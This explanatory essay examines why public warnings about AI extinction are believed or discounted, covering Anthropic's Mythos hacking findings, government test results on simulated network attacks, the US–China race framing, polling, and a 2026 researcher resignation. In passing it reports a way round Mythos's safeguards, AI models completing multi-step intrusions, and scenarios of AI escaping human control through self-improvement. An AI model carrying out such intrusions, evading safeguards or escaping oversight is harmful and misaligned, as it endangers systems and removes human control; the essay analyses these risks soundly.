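- The Next Web quotes OpenAI's 2019 statement, which expressed concern about deceptive, biased and abusive text. It called the decision an experiment and admitted uncertainty about whether it was right. IEEE Spectrum recalls an overblown reaction in the media as well as accusations that OpenAI had exaggerated. The alarm that people remember is larger than the one OpenAI gave.
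- Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer models as capable as Mythos once it had better safeguards. Releasing Fable followed that plan, although the reported way round the safeguards suggests that it may have moved too soon.
- Jones mentions Bill Gates's prediction that spam would disappear and Elon Musk's that people would walk on Mars. These were promises. They show that technology executives exaggerate, but not that they exaggerate dangers in particular.

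Extinction warnings are also hard to judge because most of them concern the future. Suppose a speaker puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% over ten years, spread evenly. Even if that is exactly right, there is a 97% chance that no catastrophe happens in the first three years, so three quiet years are barely evidence against the warning. Those years don't make the warning more credible either, because events had little chance to contradict it.

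Some warnings may look false because people acted on them. Companies and volunteers repaired flaws that Mythos found, which prevented some of the damage that could have proved Anthropic right. An alarmist could give the same explanation for any disaster that didn't happen, so it requires evidence that the danger existed, which we have for these flaws.

Thompson noted in April that the wolf does come at the end of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf". The Hugging Face incident three months later, which involved an OpenAI model, supports Anthropic's prediction that dangerous hacking abilities would spread to other models. It provides much weaker support for the claim that AI will kill everyone.

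Jones makes his best point as a member of the audience when he says he can't tell whether a newly announced "catastrophe" is real or a sign that a share sale is coming. He worries that constant alarm obscures risks he accepts as real, such as AI attacks on infrastructure, but he offers no measurements of this effect. His essay also appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a campaign group that invites readers to march against AI, so readers who are wary of speakers with a stake in the issue have some reason to doubt him as well.

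### The speaker goes on building

Newport argues that AI companies are acting wrongly whether or not they believe their own warnings. If they believe their products could cause disaster, he thinks they are morally obliged to stop and to try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he thinks they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

Skeptics can point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that he did not regard the June document as a genuine call to slow down, and that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The offer to pause also commits Anthropic to little, because it takes effect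 only if rival companies in several countries agree and can verify one another's compliance, which Nolan considers unlikely and Giansiracusa impossible.

Continuing to build AI is poor evidence that a company disbelieves its own warnings. The dilemma leaves out the possibility of believing that the danger is real but that stopping alone would not reduce it, because others would build the same thing. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave roughly this reason for dropping the February promise. The argument may be mistaken or self-serving, but people can hold it sincerely. Companies also keep selling products they know to be harmful. A reader who commented on Newport's essay pointed to the fossil fuel industry, which understood the risks of its business and concealed them.

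It is even weaker evidence about the danger itself. A doctor who smokes may be a hypocrite, but cigarettes still cause cancer. Newport could be entirely right that Anthropic is behaving badly, but that would not show whether AI systems might escape control. He addresses that question separately, when he says as a computer scientist that companies can build very useful AI products without moving towards existential harm. The real disagreement is over that claim, which the companies' motives cannot settle.

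### Resignations and forfeited pay

Employees can make their warnings more credible by giving up something that an insincere person would not be willing to lose. This is called a costly signal. For example, an employee who resigns and forfeits shares loses money, while an executive who warns about AI on television loses nothing right away.

An employee who gives up shares to warn about AI shows that they are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Suppose the sacrifice proves that the employee believes the danger is real. Suppose also that people in that job have a 60% chance of coming to believe this if the danger is real and a 30% chance if it is not, because they share an office with worried colleagues. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises a listener's estimate that the danger is real from 5% to about 9.5%. A larger sacrifice would raise the estimate further only if it also showed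 that the employee had better reasons or information.

The number of people who might have resigned matters too. Imagine a company with 3,000 employees, each with a 1% chance of resigning with a public warning if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. A resignation by an employee picked in advance would be strong evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 10. But the public hears about whoever leaves, and there is a 95% chance that at least one person would leave even if there were no danger. News that someone has resigned would therefore raise a 5% estimate that the danger is real to only about 5.2%. The total number of resignations is far more informative, since one would expect about 30 if the danger were real and 3 if it were not.

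Listeners should also discount a warning for what the speaker gains from it. Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups as rewards, but adds that they do not invalidate the warnings. An employee who leaves with shares already earned gives up less than one who leaves before receiving them. Unless a person who resigns names new facts or brings documents the public can examine, the public has to rely entirely on that person's judgement.

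### Evidence that anyone can check

Source discounting applies to testimony, where the listener depends on the speaker's word, and much less to evidence that others can check. Anthropic said that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that the flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since repaired the flaw, so it was real whether Anthropic announced it to protect the public or to impress investors.

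Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for flaws that nobody had fixed yet. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing the document changes the code. Once Anthropic reveals the details, outsiders can use the hashes to confirm that it had them in April.

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model and reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed a second simulation. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities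 advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

These results confirm only part of Anthropic's warning. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Martin compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Still, the results were a good reason to update weak computer systems, even for someone who discounted everything Anthropic said.

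In Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, a friend of his argues that outsiders need government oversight because they cannot tell real concern from fear used as marketing. The friend is probably right that outsiders cannot judge motives. The institute's tests show why oversight is useful, since testers can measure what a model does without knowing why its maker is worried.

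Checking a company's claims has limits, because the company chooses which true facts to publish and often who may test its models. A listener should still ask what it left out. The June document is harder to check than the April one, since much of its evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Outsiders can't verify its figure of eight times as much code per engineer, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In one test, a Claude model judged whether Claude had suggested a better next step than a human researcher. The judge rated Claude's suggestion better 64% of the time, but Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher took a wrong turn. When the researcher had chosen well, the figure was only about 20%.

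Admissions of this kind make the document more credible than an advertisement, but they don't establish its conclusion. Giansiracusa accepts that AI writes more of Anthropic's code and concludes only that the technology is helpful. The argument that faster programming leads to loss of control requires several further steps, which readers can assess without deciding whether the company is honest.

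### Polls and experiments on who gives the warning

Few young Americans trust the people who run AI companies. A CNBC poll in August 2026 asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted various executives to expand AI responsibly. TechSpot reports that 31% trusted Altman, 30% Musk, 29% Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 26% Sundar Pichai of Google and 24% Amodei. More than two-thirds distrusted each executive on the list, according to Common Dreams (2026). Amodei's years of warnings had evidently not earned him more trust than his rivals, at least among young adults.

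Trust in AI companies is also low. In Anthropic's own survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to Tokenfeed. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that the share who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year. Amodei describes public hostility to AI as a crisis of trust in companies, governments and the technology industry, and does not blame his own warnings.

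These questions don't measure whether people believe the warnings. Distrust could make people believe them less or more. One person who thinks Amodei is reckless may dismiss his warning as a sales trick, while another may take it as an admission and become more worried. Both would give the same answer if pollsters asked only whether he would expand AI responsibly.

An experiment could separate these reactions by giving people the same message from different speakers. The nearest example is Brodeur and colleagues' study of AI's environmental effects. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of four messages, each either positive or negative and from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

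| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
| Negative | −28.4 points | −30.4 points |

The content changed people's opinions a great deal, but who delivered it hardly mattered. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the messenger had a detectable effect on only one, people's preference for AI-enabled fridges, which could easily be chance. They cite a similar result from a 2019 experiment on home heating, in which Hafner and colleagues varied how knowledgeable and trustworthy the messenger was and found that this made no difference to people's choices.

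The source of an AI warning may still matter. Source discounting concerns speakers with something to gain, and the 2025 experiment did not include one, since neither speaker was selling AI. Both versions also drew on scientific authority, because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings. The subject was energy use, which people can picture more easily than extinction. In Engagious's focus groups, conservatives were unmoved by warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, but Engagious did not test the same words from anyone else.

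Very few studies vary the source of an extinction warning while keeping the wording the same. Most claims about how the public hears such warnings, including the claim that people dismiss them as marketing, therefore rest on commentators' reactions and on polls about other questions. A useful experiment would randomly attribute the same text to the head of an AI company, an employee who had resigned and forfeited shares, or an academic with no financial interest. Researchers would then ask participants separately whether they thought the speaker was sincere, whether they believed the danger was real and what they wanted done, since people could easily think a speaker sincere without believing the danger was real.

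## Warnings heard as part of a race with China

Someone can believe that a warning about AI is sincere and true and still conclude that the right response is to build AI faster. Race framing presents AI development as a contest that one country or company must win. Listeners who see it that way take evidence that AI is dangerous as a reason to avoid falling behind.

OpenAI began with this reasoning in 2015, when the rival its founders feared was Google. The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading laboratory working on general AI, and Elon Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if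 it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity.

In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google hurried to produce a competing chatbot. By then several OpenAI researchers had left over safety to found Anthropic, which became another competitor. Altman and Musk may have been right that Google alone would have been worse, but there is no way to test this. The experiments on articles and talks never showed a warning leading people from belief to action. The warning in this case did lead people to act, but they acted by starting another company to build the technology.

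### How a warning becomes a reason to hurry

The argument for racing has four premises:

1. Powerful AI will be decisive, because whoever has it first will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.
2. A rival will build it whatever we do.
3. If we hold back, we slow down only ourselves.
4. It would be worse for the rival to get there first than for us to get there in a hurry.

If all four premises are true, we should hurry. A stronger extinction warning makes the first premise more convincing, because a machine that could kill everyone despite the resistance of every army on Earth could presumably also defeat one country's army on behalf of another.

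*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two closely related views of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Under the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over all others. Under the extinction doctrine, superintelligence escapes human control and probably kills or permanently disempowers humanity. People who hold these views largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether anyone could control it. A listener who is convinced by a warning that AI will be powerful, but not that it will be uncontrollable, therefore has a reason to race to build it first.

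A warning that compares AI with nuclear weapons, as the 2023 extinction statement did, can be heard as a reason to race China, since the United States hurried to build an atomic bomb when it feared Germany would. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he soon launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

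Hurrying increases the chance that AI escapes control, while caution increases the chance that the rival wins. Hurrying is the better choice only if the added chance of losing control, multiplied by the harm that would cause, is smaller than the added chance of the rival winning, multiplied by the harm that would cause. The figures in the table are invented.

| Case | Added chance of losing control if we hurry | Added chance that the rival wins if we are careful | Hurrying is better only if a rival's victory would be |
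|---|---|---|---|
| Caution uses up much of the lead | 5 points | 20 points | More than a quarter as bad as losing control |
| Caution uses up little of the lead | 5 points | 1 point | More than five times as bad as losing control |

If losing control means extinction, many people could accept the condition in the first row, but few could accept the one in the second. The downside of caution therefore matters at least as much as fear of the rival. Warnings also affect which way people lean. If people learn mainly that AI will be enormously powerful, they will think worse of a rival's victory and lean towards hurrying. They will lean towards caution if they learn mainly that haste makes AI harder to control.

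The premise that AI will be decisive is open to doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that gives up safety rules for speed may gain very little. But the shrinking gap makes it easier to imagine a rival winning.

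### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, calls the idea of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that Americans created. One of his co-authors makes the case in an article for Transformer. American fears of losing such a race emerged in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and technology and defence companies soon adopted the theme. But China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading existing applications through the economy and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards general AI.

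The article also reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to build human-level AI would require. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build it, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This evidence is stronger than the wording of official documents, which can conceal intentions.

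Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that AI might plausibly reach a point where the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. But he complains that Americans say China is seeking such a lead on thin evidence, and may create the race they fear. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the American government's new AI plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures, because it opened by declaring a race for "global dominance".

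However, the rivalry is real. China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030 is competitive even if its plan concerns factories and hospitals, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have spoken of building human-level AI. In January 2026, industry leaders and experts told PolitiFact that Chinese models were only a few months behind American ones. They thought the United States had a large lead in chips, while China had advantages in talent and electricity generation.

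Senior Chinese advisers have also rejected calls to slow AI development. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026 that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao wanted rules to make AI trustworthy without holding back the technology.

China is therefore probably not sprinting towards superintelligence, but it is reasonable to expect Chinese companies to keep improving their models if American companies stop. That is enough to support the premise that a rival will build powerful AI anyway, though perhaps later than Americans fear. The rival's motive also matters, because a country that wants AI for its factories may be more willing to accept limits on superintelligence than one that believes superintelligence would let it rule the world.

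### What caution would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander estimated how much safety rules would reduce America's lead. He considered laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which ask the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that testing would cost about $25 million, adding about 0.1% to the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training a future model. People who worked at AI companies told him that delay, staff and complexity would raise the total to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits.

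Alexander puts America's advantage in computing power at ten to one. If safety rules add 2% to training costs, a company that could have trained a model 10 times larger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times larger. He equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If progress keeps pace with computing power, the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

By Alexander's figures, decisions about chip exports matter far more than safety rules. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If China could buy advanced American chips, the United States would add only about twice as much. Alexander notes that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI,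 opposed safety rules because of China but supported selling it more chips. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese systems to depend on American chips than for China to make its own. Still, anyone who regards a 2% cost as a threat to national security should be alarmed by a fivefold reduction in the American advantage.

The estimate covers modest rules, not a pause. If one country stops for six months and the other doesn't, the first loses six months. The lead may also be much shorter than Alexander's one to two years, since the experts in PolitiFact's article put it at a few months. If they are right, a pause by the United States alone could use up the whole lead.

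Most campaigners ask for restraint from China as well. The 2023 pause letter addressed every major developer, and the campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that China would sign. The premise that we slow only ourselves would then not apply, and the argument for racing would depend on whether China would agree and whether each country could check that the other was complying. Some conservative men in Engagious's focus groups raised a real difficulty when they doubted that China would accept limits.

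### Whether it matters who wins

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects to racing mainly because an AI system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. The paper adds that, as in earlier arms races, a country that starts a race may lose it, and the race may cause a war. For example, governments short of time in a crisis might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, or misjudge the balance of power because AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles. The winners of earlier arms races kept control of their own weapons, but a country that neglects safety to reach superintelligence first could lose control of it and be no better off than the loser.

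The objection is strongest against people who think haste makes loss of control likely. Someone who puts that chance at one in a thousand could accept all of the reasoning and still prefer to race. The objection also does not settle what to do if the rival is more careless. If a reckless laboratory is six months behind a careful one, and the careful one stops for a year, the reckless one may finish first with a more dangerous system.

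In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development and for tighter restrictions on Chinese companies, so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. On this view, a lead is useful because it allows time for safety work. Unlike the simple argument for racing, this argument gives the leader a reason to slow down once it is ahead. The approach works only if the leader uses the time for safety work, and a lead of a few months doesn't allow much.

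### An early experiment on race messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how Americans respond to messages about an AI arms race in a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly assigned people to read nothing more or to read one of three short news articles:

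- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

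Participants then rated how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so that it does not fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people agreed weakly with both statements. A person's view on military investment barely predicted their view on cooperation (the correlation was −0.05). Of those who supported cooperation, 29% also supported more military investment.

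Only the article that quoted Musk on the risks had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and its readers were also more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. The nationalist article did not noticeably increase support for investment, and the article quoting Hawking changed little, although it warned of the same war as the Musk article. The Musk and Hawking articles may have differed in effect because of the speaker, what each quotation added, or chance.

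The experiment does not rule out an effect of race framing. Everyone in it, including the people who read no article, had just learned that an arms race was beginning, so the nationalist article may have added little. The outcomes also concerned military spending, not the pace of AI development in general, and none of the articles warned that people might lose control of AI. A more direct test would give everyone the same extinction warning, tell half of them that China was close behind, and ask all of them whether they wanted AI companies to slow down.

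### What Americans choose in polls

In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. On another question, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

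Both questions made caution easy to choose. The careful approach included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so it appealed to people worried about national security as well as those worried about AI. The option of preventing anyone from building powerful AI assumed an American advantage. Respondents did not have to accept that caution might put China ahead.

Later polls presented the choice more starkly or asked about the two goals separately. The research institute RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 and published the results in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes surveys by the polling company Change Research, the latest of which covered 2,702 registered voters in April 2026.

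Several more polls came out in September and October 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises one by Politico. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults, and *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. An Egyptian news report, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (El Balad), gives the Quinnipiac poll's figures on competition. Reuters and Ipsos also asked people to choose between safety and staying ahead.

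| Poll | When people judged each goal separately | When people weighed one against the other |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 72% rated US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 for importance, and 37% rated it 10 | Not asked |
| Change Research, March 2025 and April 2026 | A majority supported keeping America's lead (2025) | A majority preferred stricter rules, even if that might give China the lead (2026) |
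| Politico, September 2026 | 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | Split on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind was acceptable |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | No figure | 73% put safe development first, and 23% staying ahead |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 69% thought it important to keep competing with China | 81% put safety above staying ahead in innovation |
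| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | Most thought the US must develop AI faster than China, but people also wanted to slow development | Not asked |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | About 80% thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half to compete with China | Not asked |

When people had to choose, more chose safety in every poll except Politico's. The wording may explain the exception, because Politico asked about slowing down while Change Research asked about stricter rules. People may expect, as Alexander does, that rules would shrink the lead less than a slowdown would. The Reuters and Ipsos question used the word "safe", which few people would reject. None of the polls specified how much of its lead the country would lose, so the answers don't show whether people would give up a week of it or two years.

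Concern about competition also differs by party. According to Goddard, Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise staying ahead of other countries, and the Associated Press and NORC found Republicans more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important. But Swartz reports that more Republicans wanted AI regulation than opposed it when the question mentioned that the US could lose its lead to China.

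### Why people want both

RAND's survey let people rate leadership 10 out of 10 without giving up anything else, so its results don't justify RAND's "resounding yes" to the question of whether the public regards AI as a contest the country must win. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation and 69% thought it important to compete with China, so at least half must have held both views.

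People can consistently rate a goal as very important and still choose something else over it. A mother who thinks it very important that her daughter does well at school may still keep her at home when she has a fever. Ratings and forced choices differed in the same way in the research on extinction warnings.

Some people may also think America is so far ahead of China that it could slow down and still lead, which would explain the answers CBS News received. Trump may have encouraged this view when he boasted in January 2026 of leading China "by a tremendous amount". Others may want their own country to lead because they trust it to make AI safe, so they would see no point in winning with an unsafe system.

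In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI attached more importance to American leadership, but they were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that the worry reflects how people feel about China in general. If so, learning more about AI may not reduce the worry, and campaigners may have to show that their proposals would also bind China.

### Race language in Washington

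Politicians and companies have often used the race with China as an argument against regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

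OpenAI has used the same argument to seek money as well as lighter rules. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the competition to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

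Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI, so readers may want to discount Transformer's account somewhat. But the advertisements, testimony and official submissions it cites are public. They show that companies used the race with China to argue for what they wanted, but not that the companies were insincere. Someone who truly feared Chinese dominance would also oppose rules that seemed likely to slow American companies.

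The argument that the US is in a race with China has shaped federal policy. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China, but the ban did not become law. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in July Trump promised America would win the AI race and announced a plan that could withhold some federal funding from states whose AI laws the government considered burdensome.

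### Trump's response to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. According to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), Trump told reporters in reply the next day that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged a need for some guardrails but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who he said were talking about things that wouldn't happen.

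Trump's social media posts were harsher. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reproduces one in which he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity as "a HOAX". In another, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*, he described a conspiracy against AI and data centres and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

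Trump accepted that AI would be decisive but rejected the claim that people might lose control of it. The argument for racing is most persuasive to someone who holds both views. He also thought the warning helped China, so he saw the people giving it as disloyal as well as mistaken. An engineer who tells such a listener that AI is even more powerful than he thought may strengthen his wish to win. To change his mind, she would have to persuade him that America could lose control of its own systems.

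Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and treated the apparent lack of a motive as a sign that something was wrong. Critics such as Newport and Serazio, by contrast, had suggested that AI companies gained from alarm. Trump's financial disclosures for 2026 showed that he had interests of his own, having spent millions of dollars on shares in companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

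Other Republican leaders were milder but also put competition with China first. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its competitive edge. According to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent thought that AI companies should be accountable for what they built and that America had to stay ahead. Most Americans did not share Trump's priorities, and in the AP-NORC poll 67% disapproved of his handling of AI.

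### How the warnings sounded in China

Amodei's proposal to slow down while tightening restrictions on Chinese companies gave Chinese commentators an obvious reason to distrust it. The state-owned China Daily called the appeal by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. China Daily compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The experts Qi interviewed saw little difference between Amodei and Trump, since both wanted to keep America ahead of China.

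This is source discounting between countries. An American politician may listen to a call for restraint only if it comes with measures to hold China back, but those measures make the call look self-interested to Beijing. Chinese state media have interests too, and their editorials are a poor guide to what Chinese researchers or the public think. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that China's Foreign Ministry also accused the American executives of "fearmongering".

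On the same day, however, China published a new framework for AI safety, written by an official standards body. The framework described a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, which Amodei had given as a reason for caution two days earlier, and called for vigilance in case AI developed beyond human control. Chinese officials could therefore take the danger seriously while rejecting the people who warned about it. China Daily's editorial also argued that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, although neither had accepted the call to slow down.

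## The September 2026 resignation from Anthropic and how it was understood

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Within days, people who had never followed AI risk were asking each other whether AI would kill everyone. Four days after the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

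### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Coxon was 27, had studied mathematics at Cambridge, and had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reproduces much of his thread. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the danger, and that Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

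Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

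Coxon and Hubinger were talking about different periods. Coxon's ran to the end of the decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger's ran ten years, to 2036. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over those years, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Novara Media's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, attached Hubinger's period to Coxon's words. Both men feared a later system that had improved itself faster than people could supervise it. Coxon told CNN that the worst current models could do was hack into systems and damage infrastructure, and Hubinger, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, called the risk from current models low.

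People outside the industry also understood Hubinger's 10% figure differently from those inside it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Most people would not board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, and they tended to hear the figure as that kind of safety warning.

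Coxon gave such listeners little to do. He urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. Fortune (2026) called his warning the first about AI to go truly mainstream, and asked, "So what do we do about it?" Like Hinton's interviews in 2023, the thread described a severe threat but gave the public almost no sense that they could do anything effective about it.

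### How far it travelled

Coxon's post had more than 110 million views by the next day, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* soon reported 142 million. Lichtenberg at one point equates these views with accounts, but one person can view a post many times, so fewer people saw it than the view count suggests.

A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in the Hindustan Times, described how the warning spread beyond X. Two parents in New Jersey approached Congressman Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on. A pastor in Miami took questions about AI at Bible study. Talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel wondered on air why people weren't taking the danger more seriously, and a cybersecurity executive in Texas heard about it from his parents, who are in their eighties, and his teenage children. Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI received more than ten times its usual page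 views, a record for the article. Nate Soares's publisher told him that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had sold more copies on the Wednesday than it usually sold in a week.

Reporters looking for alarmed people will find them, so the anecdotes can't show how common such conversations were. The Wikipedia and book figures are better evidence because they record what people did, though both started from a low base. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September suggests that the news reached most of the country. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that 69% of those polled said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown and more oversight, though by then they could have been following Amodei as much as Coxon.

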